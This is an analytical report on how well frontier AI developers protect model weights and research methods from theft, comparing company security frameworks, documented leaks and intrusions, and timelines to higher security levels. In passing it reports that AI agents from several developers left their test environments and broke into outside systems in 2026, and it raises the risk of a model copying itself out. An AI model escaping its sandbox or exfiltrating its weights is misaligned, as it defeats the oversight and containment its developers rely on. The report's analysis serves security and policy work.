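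### When the SL4 recommendation starts

Anthropic uses two tests for automated AI research. One is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed or will do so, with automation plausibly a major cause.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast if compute growth doesn't speed up. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year has to bring the gain of two normal years, which is 81-fold. If compute still only triples, better methods must supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). If compute instead grows fivefold a year, the faster rate that RAND reported, methods would have to improve about three and a half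 times as fast as usual.

That is close to the threefold speed-up that Redwood Research and the ai2040 roadmap use as their threshold. The plans therefore roughly agree on when the danger starts, though they describe it differently.

Anthropic now says that it has reached this point. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was not certain of this. The testing organisation METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the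 threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

Counting expected progress helps security, because a developer needs its defences in place before it trains the dangerous model. But the decision depends on forecasts that Anthropic has not fully published. It also came sooner than the company had planned for. In October, Anthropic thought automated research was plausible "as soon as early 2027", and it gave itself until July 2027 to finish a general hardening of its systems.

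### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also made commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
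| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead is almost exactly a controlled lead, since the company would use its lead for safety work until little was left. But it needs clear evidence that nobody else is close, which it will rarely have. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

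The same commitment works badly if a theft goes undetected. Anthropic would keep pausing because it believed it was ahead, while the thief caught up. If it discovered the theft, it could decide that it no longer had a significant lead, and its obligation to delay would end just when a rival had the model.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. It does not bind Anthropic if even one company refuses to take precautions or takes precautions that Anthropic cannot verify. If several companies made the same promise, they could all be willing to adopt SL4 and still never do so, because none had strong evidence about the others.

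Anthropic also says that it may pause when none of these situations applies, and in November 2026 Amodei announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to Mathur, the company wanted time to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, so only Anthropic can say when the work is good enough. But it accepts that something was delayed, because the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A voluntary delay for security is possible, though six weeks is short compared with the time needed to build strong defences.

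### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be several months of generational improvements, like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, at five times the 2024 pace.

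This is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling, so Anthropic's recommendation could be SL4 for a model that OpenAI still rates only High.

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls that it describes in general terms, such as several layers of defence and strict access management. At the Critical level, it has to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI wrote a standard, though it sounds stricter than anything in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI did not tie that standard to a RAND level or name the attackers it would have to stop.

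OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than that competitor. Like Anthropic, it does not want a less careful company to put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI sets a requirement and allows exceptions, while Anthropic makes a recommendation and commits to following it in particular cases.

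In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September it confirmed that Astra had, having paused some training and strengthened its controls in the meantime. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The cyberattack category has its own safeguards, so this case does not show how OpenAI would treat a model that automated research. It does suggest that the company treats Critical as a stage to manage and may not stop there for long.

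On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company wants the first test to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A later test would presumably cover whether spies can steal the models.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

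Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI systems, at roughly comparable cost.

For a model that can double the pace of progress, Google DeepMind recommends SL3, which is not meant to stop states, while Anthropic recommends SL4, which should stop states' standard operations. The companies seem to disagree about how soon a state could do great harm with a stolen model. Google DeepMind reserves its strictest level for full automation because anyone who stole the model and had enough chips could then quickly reach much greater abilities. But a model that doubles the pace of research would already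 save a rival months, so a state would have reason to steal it before full automation.

Google DeepMind also presents its security levels partly as advice to the whole industry, arguing that some precautions achieve much less if only one company takes them. This is true of keeping terrorists from using a model to build weapons, since they could steal one from whichever developer was least secure. The argument is weaker for protecting a lead, because a company that is well ahead benefits from guarding its newest model even if its competitors guard theirs badly. A spy can't get that model from them. The argument applies better to methods that several companies know.

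### Independent plans

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* in 2024 about what a company like his would have to get right. He divides the work into three periods: preparation, a time when AI systems do much of the safety research, and a time when they far exceed people. For security he suggests roughly SL4. But SL4, by RAND's definition, does not stop a theft that is a top priority for the attacker. A model that can do a large part of AI research would be among the most valuable targets in the world, so it would face OC5 attackers.

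Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes a more urgent view in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He assumes that AI could replace a top AI researcher by about 2027, and sets two minimum requirements for developers. The first AI to greatly speed up alignment research must not be secretly working against them, and their security must be "SL4 or higher" by the time AI can replace a top researcher. He argues that if someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself out, other safety work loses much of its value because nobody can make sure the copy's users apply it. His security requirement also covers algorithmic secrets, which he expects to need measures beyond those that protect weights.

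The longer the safety period in each of Greenblatt's Plans A to D, the more protection the plan needs. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its lead, a company in Plan C could accept a yearly theft risk of about 47 per cent for a two-month pause, but only 13 per cent for a nine-month one. For the same chance, a government in Plan B could accept a yearly risk of 10 per cent for one year and 3.5 per cent for three.

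Greenblatt's rough test for SL5 allows a 5 to 11 per cent risk of theft each year, which is enough protection for Plan C. Plan B could last three years, and over that time a defence that passed the test would have only a 72 to 85 per cent chance of keeping the weights secret. A three-year Plan B therefore needs better protection than Greenblatt's version of SL5, and SL5 is the highest level on RAND's scale. Plan A depends on states cooperating, which changes both the reasons for theft and the time available. In Plan D, the few people who would use the available time probably have to accept whatever security their company already has.

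### The plans side by side

| Plan | What triggers it | Attacker named | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for the industry | Automated AI research, or progress at double speed | Top-tier states | Roughly SL4 | None | No |
| Anthropic, for itself | The same | The best-resourced attackers | Research into stronger security | None | Its own policy, with delays only in some situations |
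| OpenAI | Fully automated AI research | Left to its own threat analysis | Undefined, with a halt until it is specified | No separate level | Its own policy, with exceptions |
| Google DeepMind | Progress at about double speed, then full automation | Only through RAND's scale | SL3, then SL4 | None | Recommendation |
| Bowman | AI doing much of the safety research | Only through RAND's scale | About SL4 | None | No |
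| Hobbhahn | AI able to replace a top researcher | Thieves and the model itself | SL4 or higher | Extra measures, no level | No |
| Greenblatt | Start of the safety period | China, in his test | About SL5 | None in his test | No |

The companies' own policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes a little further by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It sets no security level, so a company can comply by promising little. Anthropic deals with such laws in separate documents, so its recommendation of SL4 does not become a legal duty. Legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would require developers to assess security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Mathur reports that regulators could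 then block training if they found the risks unacceptable.

### Plans that leave out the methods

Only Hobbhahn's plan clearly includes protecting algorithmic secrets, and it does not set a security level for them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy mentions the company's training methods only as something it may remove from published reports.

One explanation is that the companies wrote their frameworks to prevent catastrophes caused by a particular model. A thief can misuse a stolen dangerous model at once, but would still have to build one after stealing only a training method. Another explanation is that RAND didn't publish its levels for algorithmic secrets until July 2026, so the companies had no scale to refer to before then. But a lead also depends on methods, and a paused company could lose about five months of its lead to stolen methods without breaching any clause on weights.

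Anthropic's practice goes further than its policy here. In October 2024 it planned clearance levels and compartments for access to training techniques as well as weights. In 2026 it restricted the fully unredacted versions of its risk reports, which it had shared with all regular staff, to a group of at least 200. It also plans to move more research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur. When METR published its findings on how fast the company was progressing, Anthropic removed the details of what was driving that progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

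These protections are real, but they are weaker than a standard because outsiders cannot tell how strong they are meant to be. A company could relax them without changing its policy.

### Is SL4 enough, or only the most that companies can manage?

SL4 may be a reasoned target, since RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024. A company that spent years pursuing SL5 could fall behind less careful competitors and lose the lead it wanted to protect. SL4 may also be enough for a short pause, since a two-month pause can tolerate a higher yearly risk of theft than a long one. Anthropic says security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers inside one would not have to treat each other as threats. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, the remaining thieves would be weaker states and criminals, and SL4 would be a sensible defence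 against them.

SL4 may also be the highest level that the companies think they can reach without government help, which RAND expected them to need for SL5. Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, intended to stop theft by states, for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and the company expected that it might need a higher standard. By 2026 the equivalent recommendation was roughly SL4, and the company no longer committed to it unconditionally. Anthropic has also said it doubts that isolated networks, which SL5 depends on, are feasible within the next one to two years. Its moonshot projects aim for "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't expect SL4 to stop them.

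The weakness of this second explanation is that Anthropic does not promise SL4 either. If it had chosen the highest level it was sure of reaching, it would have named a lower one and committed to it. More likely, Anthropic thinks SL4 is about the most the industry could reach together in time, though it has not said how much this influenced its choice.

SL4 falls short of what a plan with a long controlled lead needs. Suppose a rival runs ten standard operations a year against an SL4 developer, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of a theft within the year is about 10 per cent. If the rival also runs one top-priority operation with an even chance of success, the total rises to 55 per cent. These figures are assumptions, but the top-priority operation would account for most of the risk under most plausible ones, and a state would save such an operation for a model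 that automates AI research. No regime yet binds the strongest states, so by Anthropic's own rule a developer should still prepare for attacks by them.

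## How well developers protect their models now

No developer publishes an independent rating of its security on RAND's scale. The public evidence consists of court cases, companies' accounts of their own security, estimates by people who work with the companies, and press reports. Court cases are the most reliable because defendants can challenge the evidence, but they cover only thefts that somebody noticed and could prove. A company's account is usually good evidence that a security measure exists, but not that it works. Outside estimates cover what the companies leave out, but nobody can check them.

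### Outside estimates

The most specific estimate comes from *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), one of the main contributors to the SL5 Standard. She thought that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She named no labs and presented this as her own estimate.

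She co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, so she has had more contact with the companies' security teams than most outsiders. The task force aims to make SL5 possible, which gives her a reason to emphasise how far companies have to go. But she mentioned that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which one of the more basic benchmarks in RAND's 2024 study rules out. If she is right, some of the companies had not fully met SL2.

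The fictional scenario *AI 2027*, published about a month earlier, put its leading company at about SL2 and working towards SL3. This is only weak confirmation, because both estimates come from the same small community and Thiergart cited the scenario in her talk.

### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is probably the fullest public account of a leading developer's defences. The company introduced its ASL-3 protections, which include more than 100 new controls, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

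At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff devices run only approved software. Changes to the code that handles weights and security need cryptographic signatures, and some need additional reviewers. The company also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, and sets decoys to detect intruders.

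The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief who had already broken in would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. How well such a limit works depends almost entirely on the rate it allows, which Anthropic did not publish. At 100 megabytes a second, a 10-terabyte model could leave in about 28 hours, while at 1 megabyte a second it would take almost four months.

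The name ASL-3 suggests that it matches RAND's SL3, but it does so only in part:

| Defence | RAND's level | Anthropic in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys for staff | SL2 | In use |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | SL3 | In use |
| Decoys that reveal intruders | SL3 | In use |
| Protection against insiders who can reach the weights | SL3 | Outside the standard |
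| Strict limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Early version, no published figure |
| Weights on a network with no outside connection | SL5 | Possible later step |

The gap on insiders is larger than Anthropic's wording suggests. The company's standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, not only trained spies. An ordinary engineer with such access who copied the weights out of anger would therefore be outside the standard, although SL3 is meant to stop such people.

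ASL-3 covers state hackers who attack many targets with general techniques, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can attack through unknown software flaws. The second-person rule makes attacks harder for attackers the standard excludes, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop them.

In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had expected to need. That is 52 people for every 1,000 employees. RAND assumes 100 people for a standard state operation and 1,000 for a top-priority one. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because the cloud companies that host its models have their own security staff.

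Anthropic's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so at least some of the controls had gaps. Outside auditors had examined the initial design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. Anthropic also holds several common security certificates, as many ordinary companies do, but these show that a company follows a documented process, not that it could keep out an intelligence service.

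Anthropic has since done more, but it decided to delay its next model, partly to protect the weights better, which suggests that it still considers its defences inadequate for what it plans to build.

### OpenAI's controls for Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the stricter controls the company adopted for Astra that August: isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It does not specify what was enhanced or which attackers the enhancements are meant to stop.

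OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The pause delayed the company's own work, so it is better evidence than the list. It also means that some work on the company's most capable model had been going on under weaker controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concentrates on two dangers: people misusing the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The company addresses these by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and monitoring the model's reasoning. It did not list theft as a danger, although a thief with the weights could bypass most of these safeguards.

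Some of the work should still make theft harder. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, and delayed its largest training run until 28 August. A barrier that keeps an AI agent from reaching the internet also keeps an intruder from sending data out by the same route. This barrier does little against an employee who has legitimate access to the weights and another way to carry them out.

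Barriers meant to keep AI agents inside test environments have a poor recent record. In 2026, agents from several developers left their test environments and broke into outside systems, though The Next Web reports that the vendor that ran Anthropic's and Meta's tests blamed a misconfiguration.

Astra also changes how much protection a given level of defence provides. In OpenAI's tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. RAND thought in 2024 that an attack of roughly this kind might cost $500,000. If AI makes such attacks much cheaper, criminal groups will be able to do what only states could do before, and a company that has not improved its defences since Thiergart's estimate is less secure than it was then.

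Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and OpenAI is limiting who can use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. This advantage is temporary, because if Chinese models stay about seven months behind, a Chinese developer will have a comparable model in the spring of 2027.

### Thefts, leaks and intrusions

The earliest important intrusion at a leading developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government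 and had taken no customer information.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI after the intrusion, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI rejected his description of its security. Reporting on the intrusion relied on unnamed insiders, but the company did not deny the intrusion.

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose conviction is discussed above. According to the US Justice Department, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Thiergart put the total at more than 500 documents. Google discovered the extent of the theft only around the start of 2024, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. Google's security team, one of the most experienced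 in the world, therefore missed a theft by an ordinary employee for more than a year.

At least two developers have lost control of model weights. Meta's first Llama model appeared on the internet in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Both companies had given outsiders a copy, so we can learn very little from the leaks about how well developers protect models they keep to themselves.

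Fiegerman (2024) reported in October that China-linked hackers had also tried to phish OpenAI employees, using fake messages designed to steal passwords or install malicious software.

The most serious new case of 2026 involves a recording device hidden in an OpenAI conference room. A team that searches the company's offices for surveillance equipment found it on 30 September, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). OpenAI said the device used advanced encryption and could transfer data unnoticed, and that an employee had planned to plant more.

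*FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*, in The News International, gives the Justice Department's account. Someone had wrapped the thumb-sized device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room about two days earlier. Investigators later found a similar device in the bag of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

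The Saudi engineer faces charges of intercepting oral communications, which carry a maximum sentence of five years, but he has not been convicted. The complaint does not allege spying (*US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, The Straits Times). Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that he might have wanted to help a foreign government, further his own business prospects, or both. A judge first ordered him held as a flight risk, but by 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

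If the dates are right, OpenAI did well to find the device within two days. The case supports the intelligence officers in RAND's workshop who thought protection against eavesdropping was essential. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which the device could record and through which methods often leak.

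The other 2026 cases involve outside suppliers. *AI #192*, a newsletter on AI by thezvi, says security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat system its staff use, through flaws in third-party software. This is a commentator's brief mention, but the weak point resembles the one at OpenAI three years earlier. A thief who could read staff messages might learn a company's methods without access to the weights.

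Fireworks AI, which hosts other firms' models, reported two breaches in October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the first intruders used internal passwords or similar credentials to enter customers' accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. The second intruder broke into an outside cloud provider and reached tens of thousands of files. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, but frontier developers also rely on outside cloud providers. Anthropic requires such partners to use equivalent controls.

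| When | Developer | What the intruder or insider reached | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | Trade secrets on chips and training software | Criminal conviction |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of methods | Press report, which OpenAI did not deny |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights shared with researchers | Public copies |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights shared with a customer | Public copies, confirmed by Mistral |
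| 2024 | OpenAI | Nothing known | OpenAI's own report, through Fiegerman |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Possibly conversations | Criminal charges, no verdict |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Staff chat, by testers | Commentator's mention |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Customer files and partly built models | Press report, through UNN |

Most of the cases involving a developer's secrets concern files or conversations about methods. That fits the view that methods are easier to steal than weights, but it could also mean companies are more willing to talk about smaller losses.

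### Claims that spies already work inside the labs

Some people allege much more spying than the documented cases show. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed in October 2026 that there were spies inside the labs. Neither claim comes with evidence outsiders can test. People who have worked at a lab or interviewed its staff may know things they can't publish, but they may also be repeating rumours.

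A claim that some lab employs a spy is little help in estimating how safe a model's weights are unless it specifies what the spy can reach. Such a claim is plausible even without evidence. If one employee in a thousand secretly worked for a foreign state, a company with 2,000 staff would have an 86 per cent chance of employing at least one spy. If 200 of those staff could reach the weights, the chance that at least one of the 200 was a spy would be 18 per cent.

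OpenAI dismissed members of its insider-risk team, which is supposed to stop employees from passing on weights and other secrets. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays this from The Information and says that OpenAI confirmed the changes. OpenAI may have been cutting back or trying to build a stronger team, but the device found in 2026 shows that it did not stop looking for insiders.

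### What the lack of known weight thefts shows

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. That is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to learn of such a theft.

Let q be the chance that a state has stolen such weights, estimated before considering the lack of public reports, and d the chance that the public would have heard of a theft. The chance of a theft given no public reports is then q(1 − d) ÷ (q(1 − d) + 1 − q). For someone who starts at 50 per cent, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to 9 per cent if nine in ten thefts would become public, but only to 44 per cent if one in five would.

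For states, d is probably low, because the developer has to notice the theft and then tell somebody. The CIA did not notice the loss of its hacking tools until WikiLeaks published them. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion, and the public learned of it from insiders more than a year later. When AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, The Next Web noted that every incident became public because the company involved disclosed it, and that regulators caught none of them.

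The law does not close this gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. American stock-market rules require listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, though the attorney general can delay disclosure for national security. Google and Meta have been under this rule since late 2023, so the lack of disclosures is somewhat more informative about them than about OpenAI, which is not publicly traded.

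A state could also use a stolen model undetected. If an intelligence agency ran the weights privately to plan cyberattacks, the Chinese models that outsiders can test would show no sign of it. A company that used the stolen model to train a product might reveal the theft through a sudden jump in quality, but that jump would look much like one from distillation.

The lack of publicly reported thefts is better evidence about criminals than about states. Criminal groups usually make money by demanding a ransom, selling what they stole or threatening to publish it, which tends to attract attention. If the chance that a criminal theft would become public (d) is 80 per cent and the initial estimate of the chance of a theft (q) is 20 per cent, the lack of reports lowers that estimate to about 5 per cent. This modestly supports the view that leading developers can stop attackers at OC2 and perhaps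 OC3.

The record so far does not show that the defences prevented theft, because there may have been few serious attempts. A rival that is seven months behind has easier ways to catch up than stealing a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in November which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A state may also prefer to wait and steal a later model that can automate AI research. If so, the record is a poor guide to the risk of theft in the years that matter most for a plan with a controlled lead.

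### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have twice asked the companies for the missing information. In April 2026 Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. The senators asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats, whether they can stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have policies to notify the government of threats they detect (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

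On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights. He also asked for details of the measures they use to prevent such access (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

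Khanna argued that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in a single click. That overstates the loss if the leader keeps developing new models, but it is much closer to the truth if the leader has paused.

His letters are useful mainly because he asks about attempts as well as successes. If a company reported dozens of serious attempts and no known loss, outsiders would have some evidence that its defences worked. If it reported no attempts, either nobody had tried or the company had failed to notice, which would be more worrying.

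The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Khanna belonged to the minority party in the House, so he could ask for answers but not issue a subpoena by himself. Even full answers would cover only attempts the companies had noticed. The answers might also have to stay confidential, because a public list of detected attacks would show an attacker which of its methods had gone unseen.

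### An estimate, level by level

The percentages in the table are rough judgements of the chance that a typical company among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meets RAND's benchmarks for each security level in late 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 40% | 15% |
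| 4 | States, on standard operations | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | Top state attackers | Under 1% | Under 1% |

For weights, the SL2 figure is based on Thiergart's estimate and the 18 months companies have had since then to finish reaching that level. It is not higher because SL2 requires good practice everywhere, so a company can fail by forgetting a few copies or exempting a few systems. The SL3 figure is 40 per cent because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic has several of the measures, but its published standard left out the insiders that SL3 is mainly meant to stop.

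The SL4 figure is low because that level depends on hardware protections, and one of the main ones, confidential computing, was not ready in 2024. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were an early version of one such protection. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at the automated-research threshold, which it says it has reached. On these estimates, there is about a one in 20 chance that a leading developer already has SL4 protection.

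The estimates for methods are lower because most of the known losses were of methods, and because most of the security effort companies have described publicly goes to protecting weights. Anthropic's compartments may already bring some of its most sensitive projects to level 3, but to reach that level a company must handle all the methods it wants to protect this way. That would be hard for a company whose staff discuss research in a shared chat system.

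The middle of the table is the least certain part. Companies have reasons not to describe their best defences, so the true figures for level 3 could be much higher. They could also be lower, because outsiders don't know how many exceptions the companies allow and AI tools have made attackers stronger since RAND set its benchmarks. Google DeepMind's place in the group depends largely on Google's reputation for security, which the Ding case weakens. Other frontier developers may be about a level lower, since Thiergart thought some were far behind the rest.

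The figures for level 5 are the most reliable. A company could keep a new encryption system secret, but it could not easily hide specially shielded buildings, isolated data centres and a workforce that had gone through the strictest vetting, because suppliers, builders and job applicants would know. The companies' own staff are also helping to write a draft standard for level 5, which they would not be doing if their employers had already reached that level.

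## How long it would take to close the gap

Leading developers probably meet RAND's SL2 benchmarks for model weights but only some of its SL3 benchmarks. Counting from December 2026, SL4 is roughly one to two years away, and SL5 roughly one and a half to three and a half. No company has published a full schedule, so these ranges are judgements based on partial plans. The ranges are wide because a company can change its software and working habits in months, but buildings, chips, and vetted staff and suppliers can take years however much it spends.

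### What a company can do in months

The quickest ways to improve security are to delete spare copies of the weights, cut the number of people who can read them, and have everyone else use the model through an interface. A physical limit on outgoing data is easy to install, since it is only a slow link. Reorganising the research so that little has to leave the protected system takes months and accounts for most of the total time.

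Anthropic's project to check where its models' outputs come from shows how fast software work can go. It began by 2 April 2026 and had a prototype working on the company's normal traffic by the end of September. During the project, Anthropic started attaching cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic, the stream of text its models read and write. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless fault so far.

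The Foundation for American Innovation recommends other measures that need no new buildings. A data centre can treat checkpoint storage as highly sensitive, isolate the network that administrators use to manage servers, and vet the suppliers of firmware, the low-level software built into machines. It can also plan for AI-specific incidents, such as stolen weights or tampered training data.

Even this work takes a leading developer more than a few months. Anthropic has until 1 July 2027 to finish its general hardening, and it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list. In October 2026 it added data centre physical security and computing platform security to the list, because it is building more data centres of its own. SL4 also requires hardware protections and tests of employees' integrity, so a company that starts behind Anthropic will probably need closer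 to two years than one.

### What takes years

The times below are rough judgements, counted from a firm decision to start.

| Long-lead item | Time | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Private vetting of staff | 6 to 12 months | Interviews, and legal limits on what employers may check |
| Government clearances | 1 to 3 years | Needs classified contracts or new legal powers |
| Checked suppliers | 1 to 2 years | Requirements have to reach subcontractors |
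| Shielded buildings | 1½ to 3 years | Shielding has to go in during construction |
| Chips that meet SL5 | 3 to 4 years | Protections have to go into the design |

If a company works on all of these at once, the chip work determines how long it takes. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising approaches to the hardware problem. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that lets an AI chip isolate its own memory without trusting the host computer's processor, but a chip maker would still have to turn it into a product. The other is to run only a fixed set of chip programs that the company has checked cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker but complicates the company's own work. Reaching SL5 in 2028 probably depends on this workaround or on protections that chip makers are already designing.

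An ordinary building is hard to convert into a shielded one because the walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, including around every duct and cable. Location also matters, because guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is kept outside locked containers. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, advises data centre developers to check the site, the investors and the origin of the equipment before buying anything. A company that chose its site for cheap electricity may be unable to make it secure enough.

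The SL5 Standard vets staff with a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, plus interviews with candidates and their referees for the most sensitive jobs. People can start work before their vetting is finished if the company adds other safeguards. For suppliers, the company has to rank components by importance, approve manufacturers, and test a sample of chips to confirm that their security features work.

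### Two schedules for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives the activation time as three to six months. Meeting these goals means paying for buildings, chips and vetted staff years before anyone knows whether they will be needed. The Institute thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after AI research has been automated.

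In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes that the government close the gap faster through a two- to three-year programme, led by the White House and covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as attack exercises. He thinks that if American security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to do it.

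Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert existing sites. They would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Finally, they would build full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and operate with private partners. If the study took six months, the pilots a year and construction 18 months, the work would take three years without delays, which is the top of Nevo's range. A sprint that began in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2030.

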